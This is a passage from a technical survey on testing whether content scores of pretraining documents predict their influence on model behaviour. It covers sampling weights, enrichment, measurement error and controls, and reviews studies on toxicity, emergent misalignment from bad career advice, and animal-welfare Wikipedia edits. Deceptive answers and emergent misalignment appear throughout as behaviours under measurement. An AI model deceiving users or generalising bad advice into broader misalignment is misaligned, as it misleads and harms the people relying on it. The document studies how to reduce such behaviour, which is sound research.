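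To check these results, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which trains a finished model to predict chosen documents badly while still predicting other text well. Unlearning takes much less compute than retraining without the documents, but the resulting model may differ from one never trained on them. For each topic and each test, they unlearned the 200 documents with the highest influence scores and, in a separate run, 200 random documents from the same topic. With 24 topics and three random seeds, this gave 72 pairs of runs per test.

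| Test | Accuracy before unlearning | Median extra loss from unlearning influential documents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.6 points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.2 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only SocialIQA gives clear support. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. The unlearning also used the base model, but the query gradients came from the instruct model.

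This check also compares documents within a topic, so it tests the document scores that Matlin and colleagues found too noisy, not the bin averages behind their main findings. Other runs came closer to testing the averages by unlearning 2,000 documents from one topic at a time. The effects were modest, and unlearning 2,000 random documents from the whole corpus did similar damage. For both parts of MMLU, the most influential bin belonged to the industrial topic, yet unlearning industrial documents had little effect on either part. The map of bins is therefore a plausible description of where influence lies, but little causal evidence supports it so far.

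### Drawing a sample to test value scores

A sample for testing value scores needs enough documents at every score, including the rare extremes. It should also cover every topic, so that researchers can tell an effect of the score from an effect of the subject. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give every document in the corpus a value score and a topic.
2. Divide the corpus into cells, one for each combination of score and topic.
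3. Draw documents at random from each cell, and record the probability π with which each document could enter the sample.
4. Compute an influence score s for each sampled document.
5. Give each document a weight of 1/π whenever a result is meant to describe the corpus.

The estimated average influence of any group of documents, for example those with the worst value score, is then

average = Σ (sᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ (1 / πᵢ)

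where both sums run over the sampled documents in the group.

Leaving out the weights can change the conclusion. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and 4.7% of them have a harmful value score, the share that Minder and colleagues found. Researchers sample a million documents from the harmful group and a million from the rest, and find that 900 of the harmful ones and 300 of the others exceed a high threshold for influence on deceptive answers. In this unweighted sample, three quarters of the influential documents have a harmful score, which makes the value score look like an excellent guide to influence.

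But each sampled document in the harmful group represents 47 documents in the corpus, and each of the others represents 953. The corpus therefore contains an estimated 900 × 47 = 42,300 influential documents with a harmful score and 300 × 953 = 285,900 without one. Only 13% of the influential documents have a harmful score, so a filter based on that score would leave the other 87% in the corpus.

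Large weights also make results less certain. If only three of the million other documents had exceeded the cut-off, each would represent 953 documents, and one more or fewer would change the estimate by a third. For a given number of documents, the estimated average for the whole corpus is most precise when the number drawn from each cell is proportional to the cell's size times the standard deviation of its influence scores, which a small pilot sample can help estimate. Every cell still needs a minimum number of draws, because documents that the value score missed can't be found in a cell that is never sampled.

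For the same reason, researchers shouldn't save compute by attributing only documents that a classifier has flagged. Coalson and colleagues suggest running their method on a promising part of the corpus, which makes sense for reducing toxicity. In a test of value scores, this restriction would exclude the influential documents that the classifier rated harmless.

Weighting also changed the ranking of bins in the OLMo 3 study. Customer support about literature remained the top bin for SocialIQA when every bin counted equally, but it has only about 34,000 documents. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by token count, the largest positive contributions came from technical text and tutorials. Equal weighting ranks bins by influence per document, while token weighting ranks them by total contribution. Neither weighted total estimates a change in loss, because TrackStar scales every gradient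 to length 1.

Such a test is practical. Six value scores and 24 topics make 144 cells. Sampling 10,000 documents from each cell would give 1.44 million documents, or about 2.7 billion tokens at the average document length in the OLMo 3 sample. Attribution would take about 20 H100 hours with the 160-million-parameter proxy and 390 with the 1-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model would need between 80 and 5,100 GPU-hours, depending on the implementation.

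### Why the top of a sample is not the top of the corpus

The OLMo 3 sample contains 0.45% of the documents in the corpus, or about 1 in 222. If every document had been equally likely to be selected, the sample would contain, on average, only four or five of the corpus's 1,000 most influential documents, and there would be a 64% chance that it contained none of the top 100. Its ten most influential documents would typically come from the top 2,200 or so in the corpus.

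Drawing equal numbers of documents from each bin distorts the list further. A paper in the largest bin had a 1 in 4,400 chance of selection, while a customer support page about literature had about a 3 in 10 chance. The support page was about 1,300 times more likely to appear, regardless of its influence.

A weighted sample can still show what share of the most influential 0.1% of documents has a bad value score, because thousands of sampled documents fall in that range, but it can't list the worst pages to delete. If a disposition comes mostly from a hundred unusual documents, a sample of this size may miss all of them, making it look as if no documents matter much.

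A second stage of sampling can recover some of the top documents. Researchers first score a much larger part of the corpus with a small proxy model, then use the target model to score the proxy's top documents and a random selection of the rest. From the random selection, researchers can estimate how many influential documents the proxy missed. The recorded sampling probabilities have to reflect both stages.

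### Who can run the test

Attribution needs the documents the model trained on, but many developers publish a model's parameters without its pretraining data. Outside researchers can therefore run the full test only on open-data models. Matlin and colleagues name three groups of models with available data, checkpoints and tokenizers: OLMo, Pythia, and models trained on the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text.

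For other models, outsiders can compute gradients on a public web corpus instead. The results estimate how further training on those pages would change the finished model. They don't show which pages influenced it, because some of the pages may not have been in its training data and the most influential documents may not be public.

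## Comparing value scores with influence scores

Once the sampled documents have both value scores and influence scores, researchers can count how often documents with bad value scores appear among the most influential ones. Interpreting the count is harder, because a shared topic or length can create a link between the two scores, and noise can hide a real one.

### The order of the analysis

1. Write down the expected sign. If a higher value score means a more harmful text, the expected link with influence on deceptive answers is positive. If a higher score means a more ethical text, it is negative.
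2. Write down how strong the link must be to count as support, along with the cut-offs, controls and number of seeds.
3. Compute the base rate of each score band, which is its share of the whole sample.
4. Compute each band's share of the most influential documents and divide it by the base rate. The result is the enrichment.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the two scores over the whole sample.
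6. Compute the mean influence of each band, with an interval from resampling the documents.
7. Repeat step 4 for the documents with the most negative influence, which made the behavior less likely.

Steps 1 and 2 matter because almost any result can look reasonable afterwards. If stories about deceptive AI turn out to make deception less likely, a researcher could call them cautionary tales and count the result as a success. Matlin and colleagues likewise propose fixing the number of seeds and the decision rule before testing data-selection rules.

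They also recommend reporting the sign, size and rank order of influence separately, because a rank correlation can hide a reversed sign or an effect close to zero. For example, three score bands with mean influences of −2, 0 and 2 have the same order as bands with means of 1, 2 and 3. In the second case, even the best-scored documents made deception more likely on average.

A single erroneous influence score can shift the mean of a small band, so it helps to report the median too. Ruis and colleagues found that influence at the top of their rankings followed a power law, with a few documents scoring far higher than the rest. For the reasoning question whose scores fell most steeply, the top document was unrelated to the question.

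Enrichment depends on how accurately researchers label the documents. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that picks fine-tuning examples by gradient similarity, and Kim and colleagues measured enrichment in the method's selections. For a multiple-choice test, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common among the selected examples as in the pool. They made up only 0.9% of the pool, so about 97% of the selected examples had other formats. For another test, the enrichment of step-by-step answers was 2.4 with one labelling rule and 1.7 with another.

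### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers draw 5 million documents at random from a corpus, and a judge flags 50,000 of them, or 1%, for depicting misaligned AI. The researchers then rank all the documents by their influence on deceptive answers. If the flag were unrelated to influence, about 10 of the top 1,000 documents would have it. Instead, 120 do, which is a 12-fold enrichment and far more than chance would explain.

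The other 880 documents in the top 1,000 are not flagged, so removing every flagged document would leave most of the top 1,000 in the corpus. It would also remove a lot of text with little influence, since only about one in 400 flagged documents is in the top 1,000.

The next step is to control for topic. Suppose 200,000 documents mention AI, including all the flagged ones, and 480 of the top 1,000 mention AI.

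| Group | Share of the sample | Share of the top 1,000 | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged documents | 1% | 12% | 12 |
| Documents that mention AI | 4% | 48% | 12 |
| Flagged documents, as a share of those that mention AI | 25% | 25% | 1 |

Among documents that mention AI, the flag is no more common at the top than elsewhere. Picking 50,000 of these documents at random would capture as many of the top 1,000 as the judge did, so the value score adds nothing beyond the topic, and a keyword search for "AI" would have worked as well. With only 480 documents, the 25% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a small effect of the flag is still possible.

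The same 12-fold enrichment could also arise if only 160 of the top 1,000 documents mentioned AI. The 120 flagged documents would then be 75% of those 160, three times the 25% in the sample. The topic would account for a 4-fold enrichment and the flag for a further 3-fold one. Since the overall figure is 12 in both cases, we can't tell from it whether the judge contributed anything beyond the topic.

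Rank correlation can miss this pattern. If the flagged documents outside the top 1,000 are spread evenly through the ranking, the correlation over all 5 million documents is about 0.0004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even if all 50,000 flagged documents ranked above every other document, the correlation would be only 0.17, because the flag doesn't distinguish among the 99% of documents that lack it. A rubric with several levels allows higher correlations if enough documents fall in each level. Rank correlation is useful for detecting weak links across the whole sample, and enrichment for detecting links at the extremes.

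Finally, suppose that 110 of the 1,000 documents with the most negative influence are also flagged. The flag would then identify documents that affect deception, but not the direction of their effect. Ruis and colleagues found this pattern for mathematical reasoning. They compared the sources of the top and bottom documents with the pretraining mix at five cut-offs, from 50 to 500,000 documents. Text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was about ten times as common as expected at the top, and the pattern at the bottom was similar.

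### How noise hides a real link

Each value score and each influence score can be thought of as a stable part plus a random error. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the stable part. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they leave the covariance of the two scores unchanged but increase the spread of both. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two spreads, so it shrinks:

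observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of value scores × reliability of influence scores)

Measurement error in two scores weakens the correlation observed between them, an effect called attenuation that Charles Spearman described in 1904. With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.24, or about 0.29. With the same reliabilities, a true correlation of 1 would give an observed correlation of about 0.49.

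Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. When a reliability is low, uncertainty about it can change this estimate a lot. If the reliability of the influence scores could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.29 corresponds to a true one between about 0.5 and 0.7. The estimate can even exceed 1, which is impossible for a correlation. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the correction to human questionnaire data and sets such values to 1, but it is better to treat them as a warning that an assumption has failed. Researchers should also report the uncorrected correlation.

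Errors in the flag also lower the measured enrichment. In the worked example, suppose that half of the 50,000 flags are false alarms and that these documents have ordinary influence. They would account for about 5 of the 120 flagged documents at the top, and the correctly flagged half would be enriched 23-fold.

Some errors weaken the observed correlation, but related errors can make it too high. For example, the judge and the attribution method might both favor long documents. The formula doesn't correct for related errors.

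### Estimating the two reliabilities

Researchers can estimate the reliability of value scores by having a judge grade the same documents twice and correlating the two sets of scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated this kind of grading 50 times on answers to 29 questions. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini, the model that applied Maini and colleagues' safety rubric, and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Grading web pages is a different task, so these figures don't apply directly to it.

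*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating one prompt reveals only the randomness in how the judge generates its answer. Measuring the effect of the rubric's wording requires several versions of the rubric, and checking whether the judge is right requires trusted labels. Repeated rating also tends to overstate reliability, because a mistake that the judge makes every time looks like part of the stable score. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

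A classifier gives a page the same score every time it runs, so rerunning it can't show how reliable its scores are. Researchers can instead estimate reliability by training a second classifier on different labelled examples or by having another judge regrade some of the pages. They should use documents from the sample they plan to analyze, because reliability also depends on how much the documents differ. Reliability would look higher on an even mix of harmful and harmless pages than on ordinary web text.

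When there are several raters, researchers can split them into two groups, average each group's scores and correlate the averages. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) did this with human ratings of AI's performance on work tasks, averaged by occupation. The median correlation r over 200 random splits was 0.049. Because each half contains only half of the ratings, r understates the reliability of the full average, which is 2r/(1 + r), or 0.093. If the formula's assumptions hold, even an error-free score could be expected to correlate with these ratings at no more than the square root of 0.093, about 0.30.

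A second training run tests the consistency of influence scores, as a second rating does for value scores. Researchers train two models on the same data with different random seeds, score the same documents for the same query, and correlate the results. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) varied the initial parameters, data order and batch size separately, and measured the overlap between runs in the top 10% of training examples. It found that influence scores were very sensitive to data order and batch size.

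Averaging influence scores over several runs makes them more reliable. If one run has a reliability of 0.3, the average of k runs has a reliability of 0.3k/(1 + 0.3(k − 1)). With four runs this is 0.63, which would raise the observed correlation in the example above from 0.29 to 0.43. Most teams can't pretrain a large model four times, but they can estimate reliability on smaller models trained on the same corpus. Comparing checkpoints from one run is a weaker substitute, because the checkpoints share their initial parameters and much of their training. Averaging influence within groups of documents may help less than expected. In *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, averaging within groups raised the stability of influence scores across seeds and checkpoints only from 0.85 to 0.91.

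A stable influence score can still be wrong. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small image classifiers from ten different starting points, with and without each training example. On a set of 150 handwritten digits, the effect of leaving out an example was mostly indistinguishable from noise, with an average p-value of 0.331. (A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the true effect were zero.) Gradient similarity, with gradients scaled to length 1, had an average p-value of 0.003. Its scores were consistent even though the effects it was supposed to estimate were not, so high reliability can't replace the positive control with planted documents.

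### Controls

Each control tests a different explanation for a link between the two scores.

| Control | Procedure | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Compare value scores within one topic | The value score only identifies a subject |
| Length | Compare documents of similar length | Both scores depend on length |
| Duplicates | Keep one document from each group of near-copies | A single text counts many times |
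| Source | Compare documents within a website, then repeat the analysis without each large site | One site's style or layout produces the link |
| Word-matching search | Compare documents that match the query's words equally well | The influence scores mostly reflect shared vocabulary |
| Unrelated query | Use a query with the same format but without the behavior | The documents rank highly for any query |
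| Shuffled scores | Reassign value scores at random and repeat the analysis many times | Chance produced the link |

The flags should be shuffled only among documents that share a topic, source and length. In the worked example, shuffling the flags across all 5 million documents would put about 10 of them in the top 1,000, making the observed 120 look far above chance. Shuffling them only among documents that mention AI would put about 120 there, usually between 101 and 139, so the observed number is what chance would produce.

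Ruis and colleagues found that documents had similar influence on questions that needed the same kind of calculation. To check whether similar wording explained this, they wrote control questions that looked like the originals but needed no reasoning. For these, the correlation in document influence mostly disappeared.

An attribution method can go badly wrong by matching words. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. In one task, the model learned that made-up functions always return a fixed value. When the researchers added documents that copied the format of the test questions but described an irrelevant function, TRAK found almost none of the right documents, and EK-FAC also did worse.

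Removing near-copies doesn't remove documents that make the same point in different words. In the same task, EK-FAC recovered 70% of the supporting documents when each fact had one document and 45% when each fact had 50. Many similar stories about deceptive AI could therefore be harder to find than a single unusual one.

Researchers can combine the controls in a regression that predicts influence from the value score, topic, length, source and word overlap. But controlling for too much can remove part of a real effect. A story about a deceptive AI shares words with a deceptive answer, and those words may be part of how the story affects the model. If the value score stops predicting influence once the regression includes word overlap, the score adds nothing to a word search for finding influential documents, but the flagged documents may still have influenced the model.

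### Document length and short passages

The effect of length depends on how a method combines the gradients of a document's tokens. Chang and colleagues add them, so longer documents tend to have larger gradients. Xia and colleagues average them, and in their data shorter texts had larger gradients, possibly because random differences between tokens cancel out in a long average. If token gradients pointed in independent random directions, the sum for a 2,000-token document would be about 4.5 times as large as for a 100-token document, and the average would be about 4.5 times smaller. Xia and colleagues doubt that the differences are fully independent, because the tokens in a text depend on each other.

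Judges may be biased by length too, and score long pages worse because they have more room for something objectionable. Combined with summed gradients, this bias could make badly scored pages more common at both ends of the influence ranking, even if their content had no special effect.

Unit normalization (scaling each gradient to length 1) removes differences in gradient size but can favor very short texts, such as the fragments among Sindlinger and colleagues' top results. Splitting all documents into passages of equal length avoids both problems, as long as the judge and the attribution method score the same passages. Ruis and colleagues used passages of 512 tokens.

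Shorter passages also help when only a few sentences matter. A judge could flag a long article because of one paragraph in which an AI lies to its operators, while the article's influence score combines that paragraph's effect with the effects of thousands of unrelated tokens.

Yu and colleagues found that this dilution can hide nearly all the relevant documents. In a test with 50 documents for each of 50 facts, a plain dot product of gradients recovered 1% of the supporting documents. Averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document raised this to 30%. They also changed the loss. With the usual loss, the gradient for a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token, so a token that states a fact the model already knows well contributes almost nothing. They used the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], which removes this factor. This change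 recovered 35% of the documents by itself and all of them when combined with averaging the ten highest token scores.

They also tried both changes in a retraining test on real facts. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy by 30% with the standard method and 46% with both changes. Most of the improvement came from the new loss. Choosing the top tokens changed the result by at most six points, so dilution probably matters less when the evidence is spread through a document. All of these tests used fine-tuning and single-token answers, but a disposition may depend on much longer stretches of text.

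To check value scores, it makes sense to compute influence for both whole documents and passages. If researchers use the highest token scores to find text that encourages deception, they need the lowest ones to find text that discourages it. They also have to control for length again, because a longer document is more likely to contain a token with an extreme score.

### What each result supports

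The table covers the influence claim for one behavior in one model. None of the results establishes the selection claim that filtering by the value score would change how the next model behaves.

| Result | What researchers can say |
|---|---|
| Badly scored documents are more common at the top and rarer at the bottom, and this holds across seeds and after all the controls | The value score predicts influence on this behavior beyond topic, length, source and wording |
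| The enrichment disappears within topics | The score identifies an influential topic, and a topic filter would find as many influential documents |
| Badly scored documents are more common at both the top and the bottom | The score identifies documents that matter for the behavior, but not whether they encourage it |
| Enrichment is high, but most of the top documents have good scores | The score finds some influential documents, and a filter based on it would miss most of them |
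| An unrelated query gives the same enrichment | The link probably reflects a general feature such as format, so it says little about this behavior |
| Badly scored documents are more common only at the bottom | They appear to make the behavior less likely, which calls for a retraining test before anyone filters them out |
| There is no link, and reliability is low or the method missed the planted documents | The test says nothing about the value score |
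| There is no link, although both scores are reliable and the method found the planted documents | Any link with influence on this behavior is probably weaker than the test could detect |

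## What direct comparisons of content scores and influence have found

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared value scores with influence scores across a pretraining corpus. Tice and colleagues linked text about AI to a disposition by retraining whole models, but didn't attribute the change to single documents. The OLMo 3 study computed influence for millions of documents, but compared it with topics and formats, and its queries tested reasoning and knowledge. Three smaller studies come closer to this comparison, because they compare a content score or label with influence on toxic language, harmful advice and text about animal welfare.

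### Content labels in real pretraining data

Work on real pretraining data suggests that no content label has a fixed influence. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) extended the OLMo 3 analysis to two other models with public training data. As with OLMo 3, unlearning the influential documents selectively hurt performance on the matching test, but the most influential parts of the corpus differed across models and corpora.

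Influence can also change during training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) measures influence without a query. It defines a training example's influence as how much its update reduces the squared distance between the model's current parameters and its final ones. For a model with one parameter that ends training at 10, an update from 0 to 1 would reduce the squared distance from 100 to 81, so the example's influence would be 19.

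They applied this measure to 18 variants of Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints per run, and used a classifier to sort the sampled texts into 26 subjects. In the first half of training, texts about science and computing were common among the 5% of examples with the lowest influence. Later, science and computing texts made up a larger share of the top 5%, while books and literature became more common in the bottom 5%.

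The early half of this pattern is less certain because Nishida and colleagues estimated influence from checkpoints, and the estimates were less accurate early in training. On the smallest model, their rank correlation with the exact values was 0.59 around step 1,000 and 0.95 around step 100,000. Progress towards the final parameters is also very different from acquiring a disposition. Still, if the effect of toxic or ethical text shifts similarly during training, a single value score can't describe it.

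In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared choosing pretraining data by influence with choosing it by a document score that rated educational value rather than ethics. They took a 1-billion-parameter model at two points in its training, trained it for 200 more steps on the selected web text, and measured its average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| How they selected the text | Model at 10,000 steps | Model at 30,000 steps | Compute, relative to random selection |
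|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.7% | 49.8% | 1 |
| Educational-value classifier | 47.7% | 50.6% | 1.07 |
| Gradient similarity | 47.6% | 50.3% | 11 |
| MATES, which uses a small model to predict influence | 47.8% | 50.1% | 1.13 |

The classifier did about as well as the influence methods or slightly better, though all the differences were small, and it used a tenth as much compute as gradient similarity. The comparison favors the classifier, because the influence query was LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story passage, while most of the seven question sets cover science and common sense. Because the experiment compares selection methods, it tests the selection claim but doesn't show whether the educational pages were the influential ones.

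Filtering by quality score can also stop helping. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues cite experiments with limited web text in which unfiltered data began to outperform filtered data once the model had trained on the filtered part too many times.

### Toxicity

Coalson and colleagues ran the most direct comparison on pretraining text, at a small scale. They trained Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, on a billion tokens of web pages. For queries, they used RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of prompts and continuations, keeping only the continuations that the Detoxify classifier marked as toxic. They had first tried the model's own continuations, but too few were toxic and they lacked variety.

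They averaged the query gradients, computed every document's influence with EK-FAC, removed the documents with the highest scores and retrained the model from scratch. To measure toxicity, they generated 25 short continuations of each test prompt, took the highest Detoxify score, and averaged these maximums over thousands of prompts. The result, called expected maximum toxicity, runs from 0 to 1.

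Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its accuracy on LAMBADA fell by 13%, and its perplexity rose by 21%. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.) Removing any half of the corpus would cause some of this loss in performance.

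Filtering documents by a score based only on their text worked better than filtering the same documents by an influence ranking. When Coalson and colleagues substituted clean text for every document that Detoxify scored above 0.25, expected maximum toxicity fell 39%, from 0.557 to 0.339, with no increase in perplexity.

That result reflects this particular influence ranking more than influence in general. Many of the top documents scored high because of punctuation and words like "the", which appear in toxic and harmless continuations alike. Others were long, otherwise harmless pages with a few toxic words. Coalson and colleagues changed the method to address this and called the new version IF-Guide. They used a contrast query, which subtracts the average gradient for nontoxic continuations, and scored tokens instead of documents. They then prioritized documents with many high-scoring tokens,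 and selected those tokens and their immediate neighbors until they had 2% of the corpus.

They also reversed the sign of the loss on the selected text instead of removing the text, so that training pushed the model away from predicting those tokens. With this penalty, the expected maximum toxicity of Pythia-160M fell to 0.101.

The comparison between 0.339 and 0.101 therefore involves two differences at once, a better choice of text and a stronger intervention. A side experiment on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model partly separates the two, because in one version the researchers left the selected tokens out of the loss without penalizing them.

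| Training of Pythia-410M | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 0.571 | 20.8 |
| Documents with banned words replaced | 0.437 | 20.6 |
| Documents flagged by Detoxify replaced | 0.356 | 20.6 |
| Influential tokens ignored | about 0.30 | 20.8 |
| Influential tokens penalized | 0.135 | 21.9 |

The full method beats the Detoxify filter by about 0.22. Choosing text by influence accounts for roughly 0.06 of that gap, and the penalty accounts for the other 0.16.

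Even the 0.06 isn't a clean comparison of influence with content, because the influence method picked tokens and Detoxify picked whole documents. Detoxify might have done better scoring short passages, which would have removed less harmless text. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues list this among the questions the study leaves open. They ask whether influence-based selection would still beat a low-compute token classifier if both had the same total compute, and whether what it found would carry over to a new corpus.

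IF-Guide is also sensitive to its settings. When the researchers selected two neighbors on each side of an influential token instead of one, expected maximum toxicity was 0.48, worse than with the Detoxify filter. Larger models lost more fluency, and the perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 17.8 to 23.0.

The study used Detoxify to choose the queries, filter the data for the baseline and grade the results, so any kind of toxicity that Detoxify overlooks would be missed at all three steps. Coalson and colleagues therefore regraded the continuations with a second classifier, which other researchers had trained to recognize implicit toxicity such as stereotypes. Both methods reduced toxicity less by this measure, but IF-Guide still did better than filtering. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the Detoxify filter reduced toxicity by 36% according to Detoxify and 26%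 according to the second classifier, while IF-Guide reduced it by 80% and 55%.

Coalson and colleagues compared finished models, not the two rankings. They don't report how many of the influential tokens came from documents that Detoxify had flagged, so it's impossible to tell whether the classifier missed influential documents or found them but also discarded too much else.

### Bad advice

Paulo and colleagues studied fine-tuning, where they could retrain many times. They took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and trained it on 5,900 questions about careers, each with a wrong or unsafe answer. They did the same with bad advice about cars and about education. Before training, a judge model rated more than 95% of the model's answers to 44 general questions as aligned. After training on the career advice, the judge rated about 45% of the new answers as misaligned. Many of the 44 questions are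 unrelated to careers, so this is emergent misalignment.

All of the training answers were bad, and the researchers wanted to know whether some did more damage than others. For a content score they used WildGuard, an open classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. WildGuard labelled every example unsafe, so they ranked the examples by the probability it gave that label. They then removed a fifth of the examples according to each ranking and retrained, with 12 runs per condition.

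| Career examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | almost unchanged |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Removing the least influential examples made the model worse because those that remained were, on average, more damaging. Repeating some examples to keep the number of training steps the same made almost no difference, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the results. An example's length and the model's loss on it were both poor predictors of its effect.

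Paulo and colleagues also split the examples into tenths by influence and trained a separate model on each tenth. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. For the tenths in between, the rate mostly followed the ranking. Splitting the examples by WildGuard's score showed the same trend, but it was usually weaker. The score therefore contained some information about how training on an example affects the model, even though removing the examples WildGuard rated most harmful had no measurable effect.

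The result changes when the data include good advice. Paulo and colleagues trained another model on an equal mix of good and bad advice. Given a random pair of one good and one bad example, WildGuard ranked the bad one higher 99.98% of the time and EK-FAC 91.71% of the time. But removing a fifth of the data by either ranking changed the misalignment rate by a similar amount, with a slight advantage for EK-FAC. EK-FAC removed fewer bad examples than WildGuard, but the ones it removed had contributed more to the misalignment.

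To find out what made some examples worse, Paulo and colleagues had a judge model grade them for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Overconfident and clearly wrong answers tended to have more influence, but the correlation was moderate. Choosing training data by these grades changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing account of what makes an example influential.

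The printed examples suggest a difference, though. The most influential answers are absurd, while many of the least influential are merely unhelpful. One of the ten most influential tells someone returning to work to claim they were undercover for an intelligence agency. Another tells a mobile developer who wants to move into research to wait for NASA to offer a job as lead scientist. Among the ten least influential, one recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, and another recommends an introductory Excel class to a business analyst who asks about risk analysis. None of these answers is dangerous in the way weapon instructions are, so a rubric for severe harm would probably give nearly all of them the same score.

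Influence had an advantage in this comparison because its query came from the same 44 questions the researchers used to measure misalignment. WildGuard had no information about the behavior under study and wasn't designed to rank one piece of bad career advice against another. A judge model given examples of damaging and less damaging advice might do much better. The study shows that two reasonable content scores missed differences between the examples, but it leaves open whether a reader could find those differences in the text.

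Influence may also have partly measured how well the model learned the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the examples gave bad career advice a little under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on everything. An example that barely teaches bad career advice can't do much to spread bad behavior to other subjects.

Paulo and colleagues then repeated the analysis with ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families. All of them became misaligned, but the most influential examples differed between models. For the automotive advice, the influence scores of most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some pairs had a negative correlation. Noise explains only a little of this disagreement, because scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Using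 one model's scores to filter another model's data still helped somewhat, but each model's own scores generally worked best.

A document has the same value score whichever model trains on it, so a score that predicts influence very well for one model must do worse for a model that learns from different examples. If the influence scores of two models have a correlation of r, no single value score can correlate above √((1 + r)/2) with both. The limit is 0.81 for r = 0.3 and 0.71 for r = 0.

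### Animal-welfare edits to Wikipedia

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied text that promotes a value. A volunteer group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians had made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages, adding sourced material about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. The study labels passages only by whether they came from one of these edits and does not give them a graded value score.

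For their first test, Brazilek and colleagues matched 36 of the edited sections with 36 other sections from the same articles, on subjects such as company history or store locations. They used TrackStar on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rank all 72 sections for 80 queries about animal welfare and 90 general queries about the same companies and people.

| Share of edited sections among the | Animal-welfare queries | General queries |
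|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| Top 10 | 66.6% | 49.4% |
| Top 15 | 63.7% | 48.3% |

Chance would give 50%. Because each pair came from one article, the page's popularity and the company's name can't explain the difference. The general queries also make it unlikely that the edited sections ranked highly just because they were longer or better written.

Shared vocabulary could explain why TrackStar found the edited sections. One query was "Supermarket E cage free eggs" (the paper replaces real names with letters), and a section on that supermarket's egg policy would contain most of those words. Brazilek and colleagues don't compare TrackStar with a keyword search, which might have found even more of the edited sections. The test also doesn't show that the edits had already influenced Llama, whose pretraining data isn't public.

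The second test used MAGIC, which follows the effect of each document through a training run. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 edited sections and 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles, using five random seeds for each set of queries. The ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare queries were all edited sections in every seed, compared with between four and six of the top ten for the general queries.

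To validate the scores, they left out subsets of the documents and compared the measured effects with MAGIC's predictions. The predicted order was correct in all ten runs. This makes it the best-validated attribution in the three studies, but the task was the easiest. The random passages had no particular connection with animal welfare, or with the companies and people in the queries, so almost any method should have separated them from the edits. The 68% from the matched sections is better evidence of how the label performs when the alternatives are similar.

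Among the edited sections, those with concrete, dated details ranked highest most consistently. A section about a restaurant group's commitment to phase out eggs from caged hens, and an animal charity's criticism of its slow progress, was in the top ten in four of the five seeds. A section about a supermarket's promise to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027 was in the top ten in three. Scorecard ratings and short statements of a politician's views didn't consistently rank near the top. A judge asked how strongly a passage supports animal welfare might well score a politician's explicit endorsement higher than the date of an egg commitment. Brazilek and colleagues noticed this pattern by reading the top sections, but they didn't grade the sections for concreteness, so it is still an untested hypothesis.

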